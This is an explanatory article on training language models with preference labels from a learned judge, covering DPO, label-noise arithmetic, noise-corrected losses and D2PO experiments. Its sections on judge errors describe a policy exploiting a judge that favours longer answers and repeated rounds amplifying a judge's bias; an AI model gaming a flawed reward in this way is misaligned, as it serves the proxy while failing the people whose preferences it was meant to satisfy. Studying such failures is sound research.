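# Training language models on preference labels from a learned judge: benefits, failures and the cost of gold labels

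## What gold and silver preference labels are

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model such as a chat assistant. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, somebody decides which is better, and a training algorithm makes responses like the better one more likely. That decision is called a preference label. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

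A gold label comes from the source whose preferences the developer wants the policy to satisfy. In the simplest case, this is a person who reads two responses and picks one. A silver label comes from a judge, a second model that stands in for that source. The developer trains the judge on a limited set of gold labels, then uses it to label more pairs that no person has read. The judge is also called a reward model, preference model or discriminator. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, an older field in which silver labels are usually called pseudo-labels.

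Developers use a stand-in to save money. Extra responses are relatively cheap to generate, while human labels are costly (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026). A developer can get more responses by running the policy again, but usually has to go through a vendor to get more human labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. By Lambert's figures, a label from a person costs at least a hundred times as much as one from a large model. The developer therefore fixes a gold budget, the total number of gold labels to buy, and looks for ways to get more out of those labels.

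Delay also matters because the policy changes while it trains. Strictly speaking, an on-policy pair consists of two responses from the policy at that moment. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of preference training on fresh responses, allows pairs from "the current (or a recent) policy". Human labels that take weeks to arrive describe responses from an older policy. A judge can label new pairs within the training loop, though it may label them incorrectly.

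### From scores to a label

Most judges do not compare two responses directly. They score each response separately, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it in this form, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

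Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so a score of 1.2 means that a response is more likely to be preferred than one with a score of 0.4, not that it is good.

Those two scores differ by 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the judge's estimated probability that the gold source would choose the first response is 69%. The silver label is a hard label, which means it records only that the first response won. Scores of 4.0 and 0.4 would have given a probability of 0.97 and the same label. If the judge's probabilities are right, about 31 in 100 labels given at a probability of 0.69 will contradict the gold source, compared with 3 in 100 at 0.97, but the labels alone don't show this difference. The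 share of silver labels that agree with the gold source is the label accuracy, written $q$.

To train the judge, the developer starts from pairs that already have gold labels and adjusts the judge's parameters to make those labels probable. With $y^+$ for the response that the labeller preferred and $y^-$ for the other, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

For the pair above, the loss is 0.37 if the labeller preferred the first response and 1.17 if the labeller preferred the second. Training therefore widens the gap between the judge's two scores when their order is right, and makes a larger update to close or reverse the gap when the order is wrong.

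### From a label to the policy

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced for training a policy on labelled pairs. It works the same way whether the labels are gold or silver. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log u(y^+) - \beta \log u(y^-)\big)\Big], \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

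Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally a copy of the policy from before preference training. The ratio $u(y^+)$ measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, and $u(y^-)$ measures the same for the rejected response. $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labelled pairs.

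This is the judge's loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. The substitution comes from the usual goal of preference training, which is to maximize the score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known result that the policy that best meets this goal gives each response its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and the policy's probabilities can replace the score.

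At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each update gives the most weight to pairs where the policy's probabilities, relative to the reference, still contradict the label. This is sensible when the labels are correct, but a wrong silver label on a pair that the policy already orders correctly also gets a large weight.

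Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older reinforcement learning method, uses the judge's scores directly. It samples a response, subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model from the response's score, and raises or lowers the response's probability according to the result. A lead of 3.6 points therefore counts for more than a lead of 0.8, whereas in DPO on hard labels both leads produce the same label.

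### Three practices under similar names

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy on silver labels. Its judge scores two on-policy responses, the higher-scoring one becomes $y^+$, and the policy takes a DPO step. The judge learns only from gold labels, which the method keeps collecting during training. The reasoning is that a model may need fewer examples to learn to assess responses than to learn to write them.

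Silver labels can also help train the judge itself. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a judge on a small labelled set, have it label a much larger unlabelled set, keep the labels in which it has high confidence, and train it again on the original and new labels combined. The judge reads both responses together, rather than scoring each separately, and outputs the letter A or B. The probability of the letter serves as the preference probability. They aim to improve the judge, and measure it mainly by its accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set of 2,985 labelled pairs. Higher accuracy there does not show that a policy trained on the judge's labels would also improve.

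In the remaining practice, the developer asks a general language model, called an LLM judge, which of two responses is better, often with written criteria in the prompt. This practice is commonly called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert traces its wide use to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model picks the response that better fits a written principle. The judge is not trained on the gold labels at hand, so whatever it captures about human preferences comes from its earlier training and the prompt.

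For everyday requests, a prompted judge and a trained one may be nearly interchangeable. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds on pairs of responses to real users' prompts. For helpfulness, the best prompted model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) picked the right response 83.8% of the time, and the best trained judge (Eurus-RM-7B) did so 81.8% of the time. But GPT-4 supplied the labels that counted as right, so the test partly measures how much one language model agrees with another.

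On more specific tasks, models trained on human gold labels predict people's preferences noticeably better than prompted judges do. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared chatbot answers that drew on personal details from their own past chats with answers that did not. On 291 pairs with a clear preference, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, a prompted LLM judge predicted their choices 59.6% of the time, and a small model trained on other participants' choices did so 72.8% of the time. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, found a smaller gap on long research reports. GPT-5, since overtaken by newer models, agreed with experts on 59.9% of pairs when asked directly. Agreement rose to 65.7% when a language model applied grading criteria written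 by a much smaller model, which had been trained on expert preferences to write them.

### Where the idea came from

Silver labels predate the language models they now train. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier learns from a few labelled examples, predicts labels for many unlabelled ones, and trains on those predictions. He et al. cite Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) and Lee (2013) as sources for their method.

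Learning from comparisons developed separately. Christiano and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on people's comparisons in 2017, and from 2019 researchers used the same approach to train language models to write summaries and stories, and then to follow general instructions. They typically fitted a judge to human comparisons and optimised the policy against its scores, so the judge already replaced people in rating every response the policy sampled. DPO removed the separate judge in 2023, but researchers soon brought it back to label new pairs for DPO-style training. Singhal and colleagues describe that step as silver-labelling.

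### What counts as gold

In experiments, the gold source is often a formula or another model instead of a person. Singhal and colleagues use several formulas, one of which counts the distinct nouns in a 50-token response. For realistic chat, they use scores from GPT-4 and, in a separate run, from another team's reward model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) says that the ideal source would be a group of human labellers or a closed commercial model, but simulates it with a preference model with 8 billion parameters.

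When a formula or a model replaces people as the gold source, it can label any pair on demand, so researchers can check the policy against it at every stage of training. This would be far too slow with people. The drawback is that a formula gives the same answer every time, so a judge that learns from it could in principle reach 100% label accuracy, which is not possible with human labels.

Experts often disagree about preference labels. Lv and colleagues had at least three experts, from a pool of 16, label each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement beyond chance was highest for law and regulation and lowest for the arts. The team had filtered out weak reports first to make the comparisons hard.

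They call 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on such labels, which seems too strong. It would hold if experts agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on all the rest. But if about 83% of experts leaned the same way on every pair, two experts would still agree about 71% of the time, and a model that always picked the more popular side would match a three-expert majority on roughly 92% of pairs. The share of unanimous verdicts fits either case about equally well. So a judge with, say, 70% accuracy against human labels could be close to the limit or well below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

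People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the scale had a middle option, so some of the changes may be moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, the result suggests that some apparent disagreement between people comes from each person's answers varying from day to day.

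Agreement figures also depend on the form of the question. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social skills in language models, three annotators chose among four possible answers to each item, and all three agreed on only 39.2% of items. *TaP* (2025), which had human annotators choose between two responses or declare a tie, reports agreement near 80%.

The same *TaP* study found that language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. The models are therefore consistent, but they may still be wrong. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Human noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, but collecting more labels from a judge that systematically scores longer answers too high will not remove that error.

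## Theory: why labels from a trained judge can help, and what they cannot add

A judge computes each silver label from its gold training labels, its pretraining and the text of the two responses. The gold source does not label the new pair, so the silver label adds no new information about what people prefer. Policies often still improve when developers train them on these labels, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

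Information theory makes the puzzle precise with a result called the data processing inequality. Let $T$ stand for people's preferences, $G$ for the gold labels, $P$ for whatever the models absorbed in pretraining, and $S$ for the silver labels. People's preferences affect $S$ only through $G$ and $P$, so

$$I(T;S) \le I(T;G,P)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing data can lose information about its source but cannot create any. Sampling more responses does not get round the limit. As *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out, randomness inside a training procedure adds no information about the source unless it depends on something correlated with that source.

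The same work argues that the inequality rules out a benefit only in closed pipelines, where no information enters from outside. Pretraining can therefore matter, because a judge built on a larger or differently trained model may contain information about people's preferences that the policy lacks, and its labels can pass some of this on. If the judge and the policy start from the same model, they share $P$, so the judge has no extra information from pretraining to pass on.

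The inequality also assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in cipher. In the standard sense, the message holds full information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates information that the reader can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar argument about synthetic training data. By analogy, the gold labels may be enough to determine which of two new responses people would prefer, but DPO on the gold pairs may fail to extract the answer. A judge that works out the answer and records it as a silver label could then help, though this argument doesn't show that it does.

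### When a judge changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, using a judge does not change the resulting policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and gold labellers choose A three times out of four. The judge that best fits these labels scores A higher than B by $\log 3$, because $\sigma(\log 3)$ is 0.75. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the policy that best trades the judge's score against the KL penalty writes A three times as often as B. DPO on the gold labels alone leads to the same policy, because its loss is lowest when the policy's odds are three to one.

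The general proof covers any number of gold labels and any choice of pairs. It assumes exact optimisation and that the judge and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules. With a reference model, it also assumes that the policy can represent the ideal DPO solution. Ordinary practice comes close to meeting the condition on scoring rules, because developers make a judge by copying the policy's network and replacing the last layer with one that outputs a score. According to this theory, silver labels from such a judge should bring no gain.

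In experiments they do. Swamy and colleagues used human preferences between summaries of forum posts, and Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. On the direct route, they ran DPO on the gold pairs. On the silver route, they trained a judge on the same gold pairs from the same starting model, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO with the summary the judge scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. Both routes used the same settings and number of training steps.

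The silver route's win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the policy's summary, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. This gap stayed roughly constant when the team trained on smaller fractions of the gold labels. With 600 test posts, chance typically moves a win rate by about two points, so it does not explain the gap. Biases in GPT-4o's judgments probably don't explain it either, because the silver route also scored better on the training objective, which the team calculated without GPT-4o. The direct route did not simply need more training, since a second pass over the gold pairs helped less than a pass over silver pairs.

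### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues think the gain appears when a good judge is simpler to learn than a good writer. In their maze example, a model that judges routes only needs to learn that a route which reaches the exit without crossing a wall beats any route that doesn't, while a model that writes routes needs to learn the right turn at every junction. A limited set of comparisons could teach the simple rule without teaching many of the turns.

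In their account, training a judge tends to find a simple scoring rule that fits the gold labels. Training the policy against that judge then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO on the gold pairs searches all policies, including many that fit the labels for complicated and accidental reasons. They prove that if DPO could search only the policies that are best under a simple rule, the two routes would again give the same result. Nobody has a direct way to impose that restriction, so in practice it is imposed by training against a judge. Singhal and colleagues built D2PO on much the same reasoning.

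On the summarisation task, a judge much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as a judge the same size as the policy, and a much larger judge was no better. This is some evidence that judging summaries takes a fairly simple rule.

The account also predicts that the gain should vanish where judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and silver labels improved the win rate by only about 1 point. In the other, the gold source was ROUGE-L, a formula that roughly counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the right order. A perfect judge for this task would have to memorize the reference summaries, and a model that had memorized them could copy them out. Silver labels brought no improvement. An extra pass over the gold pairs raised the ROUGE-L score slightly,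 so the policy had not already reached the maximum.

Both results fit the account, but each could have another explanation. A two-word summary leaves so few options that the gold pairs may already cover most of what the policy could write, which would also remove the gain. On the ROUGE-L task, the judge receives the post but not the reference summary, so it may have labelled new summaries badly, and inaccurate labels would also bring no gain.

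*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of the reasoning. After DPO, a policy can also serve as a judge, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its score. Researchers had found that these implicit judges tend to be less accurate than separate ones. One suggested reason was that an implicit judge has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Swamy and colleagues take this difference in accuracy as support for their account.

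Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit judge can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones without becoming good at generating correct ones. Its score depends on how much a response's probability has risen, not on how high it is. To separate correct responses from incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$, the probability of generating a correct response needs to grow by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A probability of one in a trillion would become roughly one in 45 million, so the model could score correct responses above incorrect ones and still almost never generate a correct one.

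They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be very hard to find. An implicit judge with about 1 billion parameters picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but generated no valid routes itself. A separate judge picked the valid route in 98.0% of pairs.

They attribute this to implicit judges depending too much on exact wording. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of judge learned this perfectly. When the team reworded the responses but kept their meaning, the separate judge's accuracy stayed at 100% and the implicit judge's fell to about 2%, far below chance. In more realistic tests, implicit judges were also less robust to paraphrase and translation, but they did as well as separate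 judges or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics.

This removes one argument for Swamy and colleagues' account, but the gap they measured between policies remains. It also suggests another reason for that gap. Separate judges seem to have their advantage on responses whose wording does not appear in the gold set, and a silver-labelling judge has to score such responses.

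Swamy and colleagues tested several rival explanations. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for silver labelling, which should have helped further if extra training pairs work by making optimisation easier, but the policy barely improved. To test whether judges gain more than policies do from varied training data, they replaced the human labels with GPT-4o's labels on pairs that the starting policy had written. Silver labelling still improved the policy that DPO had produced from this narrower data.

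Another result from the GPT-4o experiment fits their account less well. When silver labelling began from the starting policy instead, it did only about as well as DPO on GPT-4o's own labels. If the benefit came purely from a simpler judge, silver labelling should have done better here too. It did better only when the judge compared responses from a policy whose responses had already shifted away from those in the gold pairs, so the choice of pairs probably matters as well.

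### Coverage: correcting the mistakes the policy makes now

A comparison mostly teaches the policy about responses like the two it contains. If the starting policy wrote all the pairs and rarely writes an excellent response, few pairs compare a good response with an excellent one. After some training, the policy writes good responses more often. New on-policy pairs then include more comparisons of good responses with excellent ones, and they show the mistakes the policy still makes instead of those it has stopped making.

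Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, put this into mathematical form. They use $C$ for a coverage coefficient, which is large when the starting policy rarely produces the kinds of response that distinguish the target policy. $R$ limits how far the target can lie from the start, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the developer will accept. With pairs from the starting policy alone, any method needs at least on the order of

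$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of

$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{and}\quad C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

With fixed pairs, poor coverage raises the number of labels needed for each increase in precision. On-policy training reduces this number because each round improves the coverage of the next. If $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and we ignore the constants, fixed pairs need about 100,000 labels and on-policy training needs about 4,900. This is a ratio of about 20 to 1, though the constants could change it a great deal. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks further, both requirements grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the ratio stays the same but the number of labels saved rises.

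The proof uses a simplified class of policies and assumes that every label follows the gold source's true preference probabilities. Kim and colleagues note that with any other labeller, the policy converges to that labeller's preferences. A static judge can therefore improve coverage but not judgement. Labelling fresh pairs helps to the extent that what the judge learned from old pairs holds for new ones.

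Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. They cite a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO on fixed pairs needs better coverage because it cannot otherwise hold the policy close to the reference, but respond that both routes in their experiments used the same DPO penalty. This response is not fully convincing, because the proof concerns the penalty's effect on responses missing from the data, where the same formula can have different effects. They offer better evidence when they report that adding a direct KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap in earlier studies.

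Repeated rounds carry a risk that Kim and colleagues also describe. Developers often use the policy from the previous round as the new reference model. If each round fully optimises the same scores $r$, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. With $\beta$ at 1, a response that the judge scores 0.8 higher than another gains a factor of 2.2 in relative odds after one round and a factor of 55 after five. The judge has learned nothing in between. The later rounds apply the same opinion again, until the policy writes only the highest-scoring response. Keeping the original reference model avoids this.

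### What a wrong label costs

The coverage argument assumes correct labels, so the next step is to put a price on errors. Suppose that every silver label has the same chance $q$ of agreeing with the gold label, independently of all the others. Let $y^+$ be the response that the gold source prefers, whatever the judge decides, and let $h$ be the policy's margin in its favour:

$$h = \beta \log \frac{u(y^+)}{u(y^-)}$$

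As in the DPO loss, $u(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.

With a correct label, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$, and its gradient pushes $h$ up with strength $1-\sigma(h)$. A wrong label swaps the two responses and pushes $h$ down with strength $\sigma(h)$. The average push is

$$q\,\big(1-\sigma(h)\big) - (1-q)\,\sigma(h) = q - \sigma(h)$$

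At the start of training, $h$ is 0 and $\sigma(h)$ is one half. The average push from the gradient is then $q - \tfrac12$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for perfect labels. Wrong labels therefore multiply the average push by $2q-1$, which is a half at 75% accuracy and a fifth at 60%.

At the start of training, a wrong label reverses a gradient without changing its size. If a fraction $q$ of the silver labels are correct, the average gradient is therefore multiplied by $2q-1$, while the scatter between individual gradients stays about the same. Random scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes $1/(2q-1)^2$ times as many silver labels as clean ones to get the same ratio of signal to noise. This makes $n$ silver labels equivalent to roughly $n(2q-1)^2$ clean ones.

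Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor in a different way in *Provably Robust DPO*. They analyse a version of DPO corrected for labels that flip at random at a known rate, and find that it needs about $1/(2q-1)^2$ times as many labels as DPO on clean data for the same guarantee. This factor comes from comparing two upper bounds, so it is only a guide to how many more labels are needed in practice.

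| Label accuracy $q$ | Gradient factor $2q-1$ | Clean labels that 64,000 silver labels are worth | Best-fitting margin $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 2,560 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 10,240 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 16,000 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 23,040 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 40,960 | 2.20 |

Small gains in accuracy help a lot near the bottom of this range. Raising $q$ from 0.6 to 0.7 has the same effect as quadrupling the number of silver labels. The formula no longer applies below 0.5, because the labels are then wrong more often than right.

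The discount is relative to clean labels on the same pairs. If the gold pairs come from an older policy and the silver pairs are on-policy, the silver pairs' better coverage may make up for part of it. The formula also treats mistakes on close pairs and clear pairs as equally harmful. A judge is likely to make more of its mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label matters less, and in that case the actual harm is smaller than the formula implies.

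The last column shows what happens if many labels arrive for the same pair, each with a fresh chance of error. The average push $q-\sigma(h)$ falls to zero when $\sigma(h) = q$, which means that

$$h = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The policy settles on a finite preference for the better response, but this limit is loose in practice. At $q = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy settles only after the relative odds of the better response have risen about 59,000-fold.

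This calculation suits people who label the same pair independently. A judge with fixed scores returns the same answer every time, so asking it again adds no information, and the repeated labels keep pushing the margin towards whichever response it picked.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

Taken literally, the formula $n(2q-1)^2$ conflicts with the data processing inequality. Suppose a developer starts from the policy's own model and trains a judge on 4,000 gold labels, reaching 75% accuracy. By the formula, 64,000 of the judge's labels would be worth 16,000 gold labels and 640,000 would be worth 160,000, so the developer could learn people's preferences to any precision by generating more judge labels. In reality, a fixed number of gold comparisons supports only a limited gain in reward.

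The assumption that fails is independence. All the silver labels come from one judge, which learned from one sample of gold labels, so its errors tend to go together. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If the errors in $n$ labels have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they average out only as well as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho$ at just 0.001, 64,000 labels average out like 985, before any discount for accuracy. No number of labels would ever count for more than 1,000.

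A judge that always prefers the longer response has a label accuracy of 0.6 on prompts where people prefer the longer one 60% of the time. A judge that makes random mistakes on 40% of pairs has the same accuracy, and the average gradient factor is 0.2 for both. With random mistakes, the expected factor is 0.2 on every pair, so training slowly moves every pair in the right direction. With the length judge, the factor is $+1$ on 60% of pairs and $-1$ on the other 40%. Extra labels do not cancel the length judge's mistakes, because it applies the same rule to every pair.

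The policy can learn that rule easily, so it writes longer responses. New on-policy pairs then compare long responses with even longer ones. As this continues, people are likely to prefer the longer one less often, so the judge's accuracy may fall below the 60% the developer first measured. The developer cannot distinguish this judge from one with random errors using a single accuracy figure, and would need to break accuracy down, for instance by whether the gold source preferred the longer or the shorter response.

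Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found a milder version of this bias. They used implicit judges to label new responses from policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and paired the best and worst responses to each prompt. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. In UltraFeedback, the preference data used to train these policies, winners and losers had similar lengths. Longer answers are sometimes better, so some of the gap may not be error. But the original data had no gap of this size, which suggests that much of it came from the judge.

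Chen and colleagues subtracted a small per-character penalty from the score, choosing its size to bring the average length difference as close to zero as possible. The difference fell to $-21$ characters. They also mixed some original preference pairs back into the training data to limit the policy's dependence on an imperfect judge. The length penalty worked because they knew which bias to look for and could measure it without new gold labels. A bias towards confident but false claims, for example, would be much harder to find and remove this way.

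### Noise-corrected losses

Researchers have also changed the DPO loss to allow for wrong labels. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a labelled pair, $\mathcal{L}'$ for the loss with the two responses swapped, and $e$ for the assumed error rate, so that $e = 1-q$ if the developer has it right. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses a weighted mixture of the two:

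$$(1-e)\,\mathcal{L} + e\,\mathcal{L}'$$

This prevents a single label from pushing the margin above $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, but it also weakens the signal. At $q = 0.75$, the average push at the start of training is 0.5 with clean labels, 0.25 with ordinary DPO on noisy labels, and 0.125 with cDPO on noisy labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead subtract the swapped loss and rescale the result, in a method they call robust DPO, or rDPO:

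$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L} - e\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over random errors, this loss equals the loss from clean labels. In the same example, each correct label pushes with a strength of 1 and each wrong label pushes back equally hard, so the average is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, as with clean labels. Individual updates are twice as large as in ordinary DPO and therefore noisier. The correction removes the bias that random errors cause, but the developer still needs more labels.

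The correction worked well in their main test. They trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the gold source, and flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. Clean labels gave an average reward of 0.99. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. The correction also helped when they trained a judge on the flipped labels and then trained the policy with PPO, raising the reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The task suits the method because the team knew the exact error rate and had removed close pairs beforehand.

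Later results are less favourable. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested cDPO and rDPO on safety preferences with up to 30% of labels flipped. Performance declined more slowly with both methods than with ordinary DPO, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. The paper proposes a competing method, so its comparison may be biased against these two, though it tested exactly the kind of random error that they address.

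Both corrections use a single error rate for every pair, although a real judge is more likely to mislabel some pairs than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticises cDPO for this and proposes a loss in which the chance of a flipped label depends on the example. This is more realistic, but the developer still has to estimate which labels are flipped.

For the length judge, the true error rate is 0 on pairs where people prefer the longer response and 1 on pairs where they prefer the shorter. A developer who measures 60% accuracy and sets $e = 0.4$ in rDPO multiplies the gradient from every pair by 5 at the start of training, including pairs with wrong labels. The policy then moves towards longer responses five times as fast. To reverse the wrong labels, the developer has to know which pairs have them. Without a good guess about the bias, this requires gold labels on the kind of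 pair the judge mislabels.

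## Controlled experiments: the same gold budget with and without silver labels

The judge mislabels different kinds of pairs as the policy trains, so D2PO spreads most of its gold budget across training instead of using it all at the start. Singhal and colleagues used D2PO to test whether a fixed gold budget produces a better policy when a judge adds silver labels.

### How D2PO works

Word Collector, one of their test tasks, is a simple way to see the method at work. The policy answers a chat prompt in 50 words and earns one point for each word it uses from a list of 30, so the highest possible reward is 30. Singhal and colleagues first train the policy and the judge on the same 1,600 gold-labelled pairs, with DPO for the policy and the Bradley-Terry loss for the judge. Each round of the main loop then has five steps:

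1. The policy writes two responses to each of 32 prompts.
2. The judge scores both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred response.
3. The policy trains on these 32 silver labels with DPO.
4. The gold formula labels the two pairs on which the judge's scores were closest.
5. The judge trains on the two gold labels, and so does the policy. The next round starts with new pairs.

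After 2,000 rounds, the loop has used 4,000 gold labels and 64,000 silver ones, or 16 silver labels for every gold one.

The judge never trains on silver labels, because that could reinforce its own mistakes. Step 4 uses the gold budget to label the pairs the judge is least certain about, although choosing pairs at random generally worked about as well.

Singhal and colleagues ran the loop on four synthetic tasks and one chat task, which they tried with two different gold sources:

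| Task | Gold source | Policy size (parameters) | Gold labels in the loop | Silver labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | Words used from a list of 30 | 125 million | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Unique Nouns | Distinct nouns in 50 tokens | 125 million | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Log-probability under a larger model minus log-probability under a smaller one | 125 million | 2,000 | 64,000 |
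| Math Expressions | Closeness to the correct working | 1.3 billion | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's score from 1 to 5 | 7 billion | 500 | 6,400 |
| UltraFeedback | Eurus, another team's reward model | 7 billion | 3,000 | 48,000 |

In Contrastive Distillation, the policy continues the opening words of a Wikipedia article. Its reward is higher when the text is likely under a model with 1.3 billion parameters and unlikely under one with 125 million. In Math Expressions, the only task with a single right answer, the policy writes out the steps for evaluating an expression such as ((5 + 1) * 2) and loses a point for each edit needed to correct its working.

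The synthetic tasks test how efficiently a policy learns whatever the gold source rewards, so a high reward doesn't mean that the writing is good. For example, one response to a prompt asking for a time-tracking app scored 40 on Unique Nouns, though it was little more than a string of nouns beginning "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store".

Singhal and colleagues compared D2PO with four simpler methods on the same gold budget:

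- **Offline DPO** trains the policy on gold-labelled pairs collected before training and uses no judge.
- **DPO with a static judge** trains the judge once on those pairs, then trains the policy on 64,000 silver labels for its own fresh responses.
- **PPO with a static judge** uses the same judge but trains the policy on its scores.
- **Gold-only online DPO** buys gold labels on fresh pairs throughout training, as D2PO does, but adds no silver labels.

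The first three methods get their whole budget at the start (5,600 gold labels on Word Collector). The gold-only method starts with the same 1,600 labels as D2PO and collects the other 4,000 during training. Comparing this method with D2PO shows what the silver labels add.

### What the silver labels added

D2PO finished with a higher gold reward than the gold-only method on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation. On Unique Nouns it reached the maximum sooner, and on Math Expressions it showed no clear advantage. These results average three runs, with the reward measured on 200 held-out prompts. The offline methods did much worse than both online methods on the same budget.

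The gold-only method trains on far fewer pairs than D2PO, so D2PO might have won only because its policy received more updates. To check this, Singhal and colleagues let the gold-only policy reuse each batch of labels on Word Collector:

| Passes over each batch of gold labels | Total training examples | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16.2 |
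| 8 | 32,000 | 12.3 |
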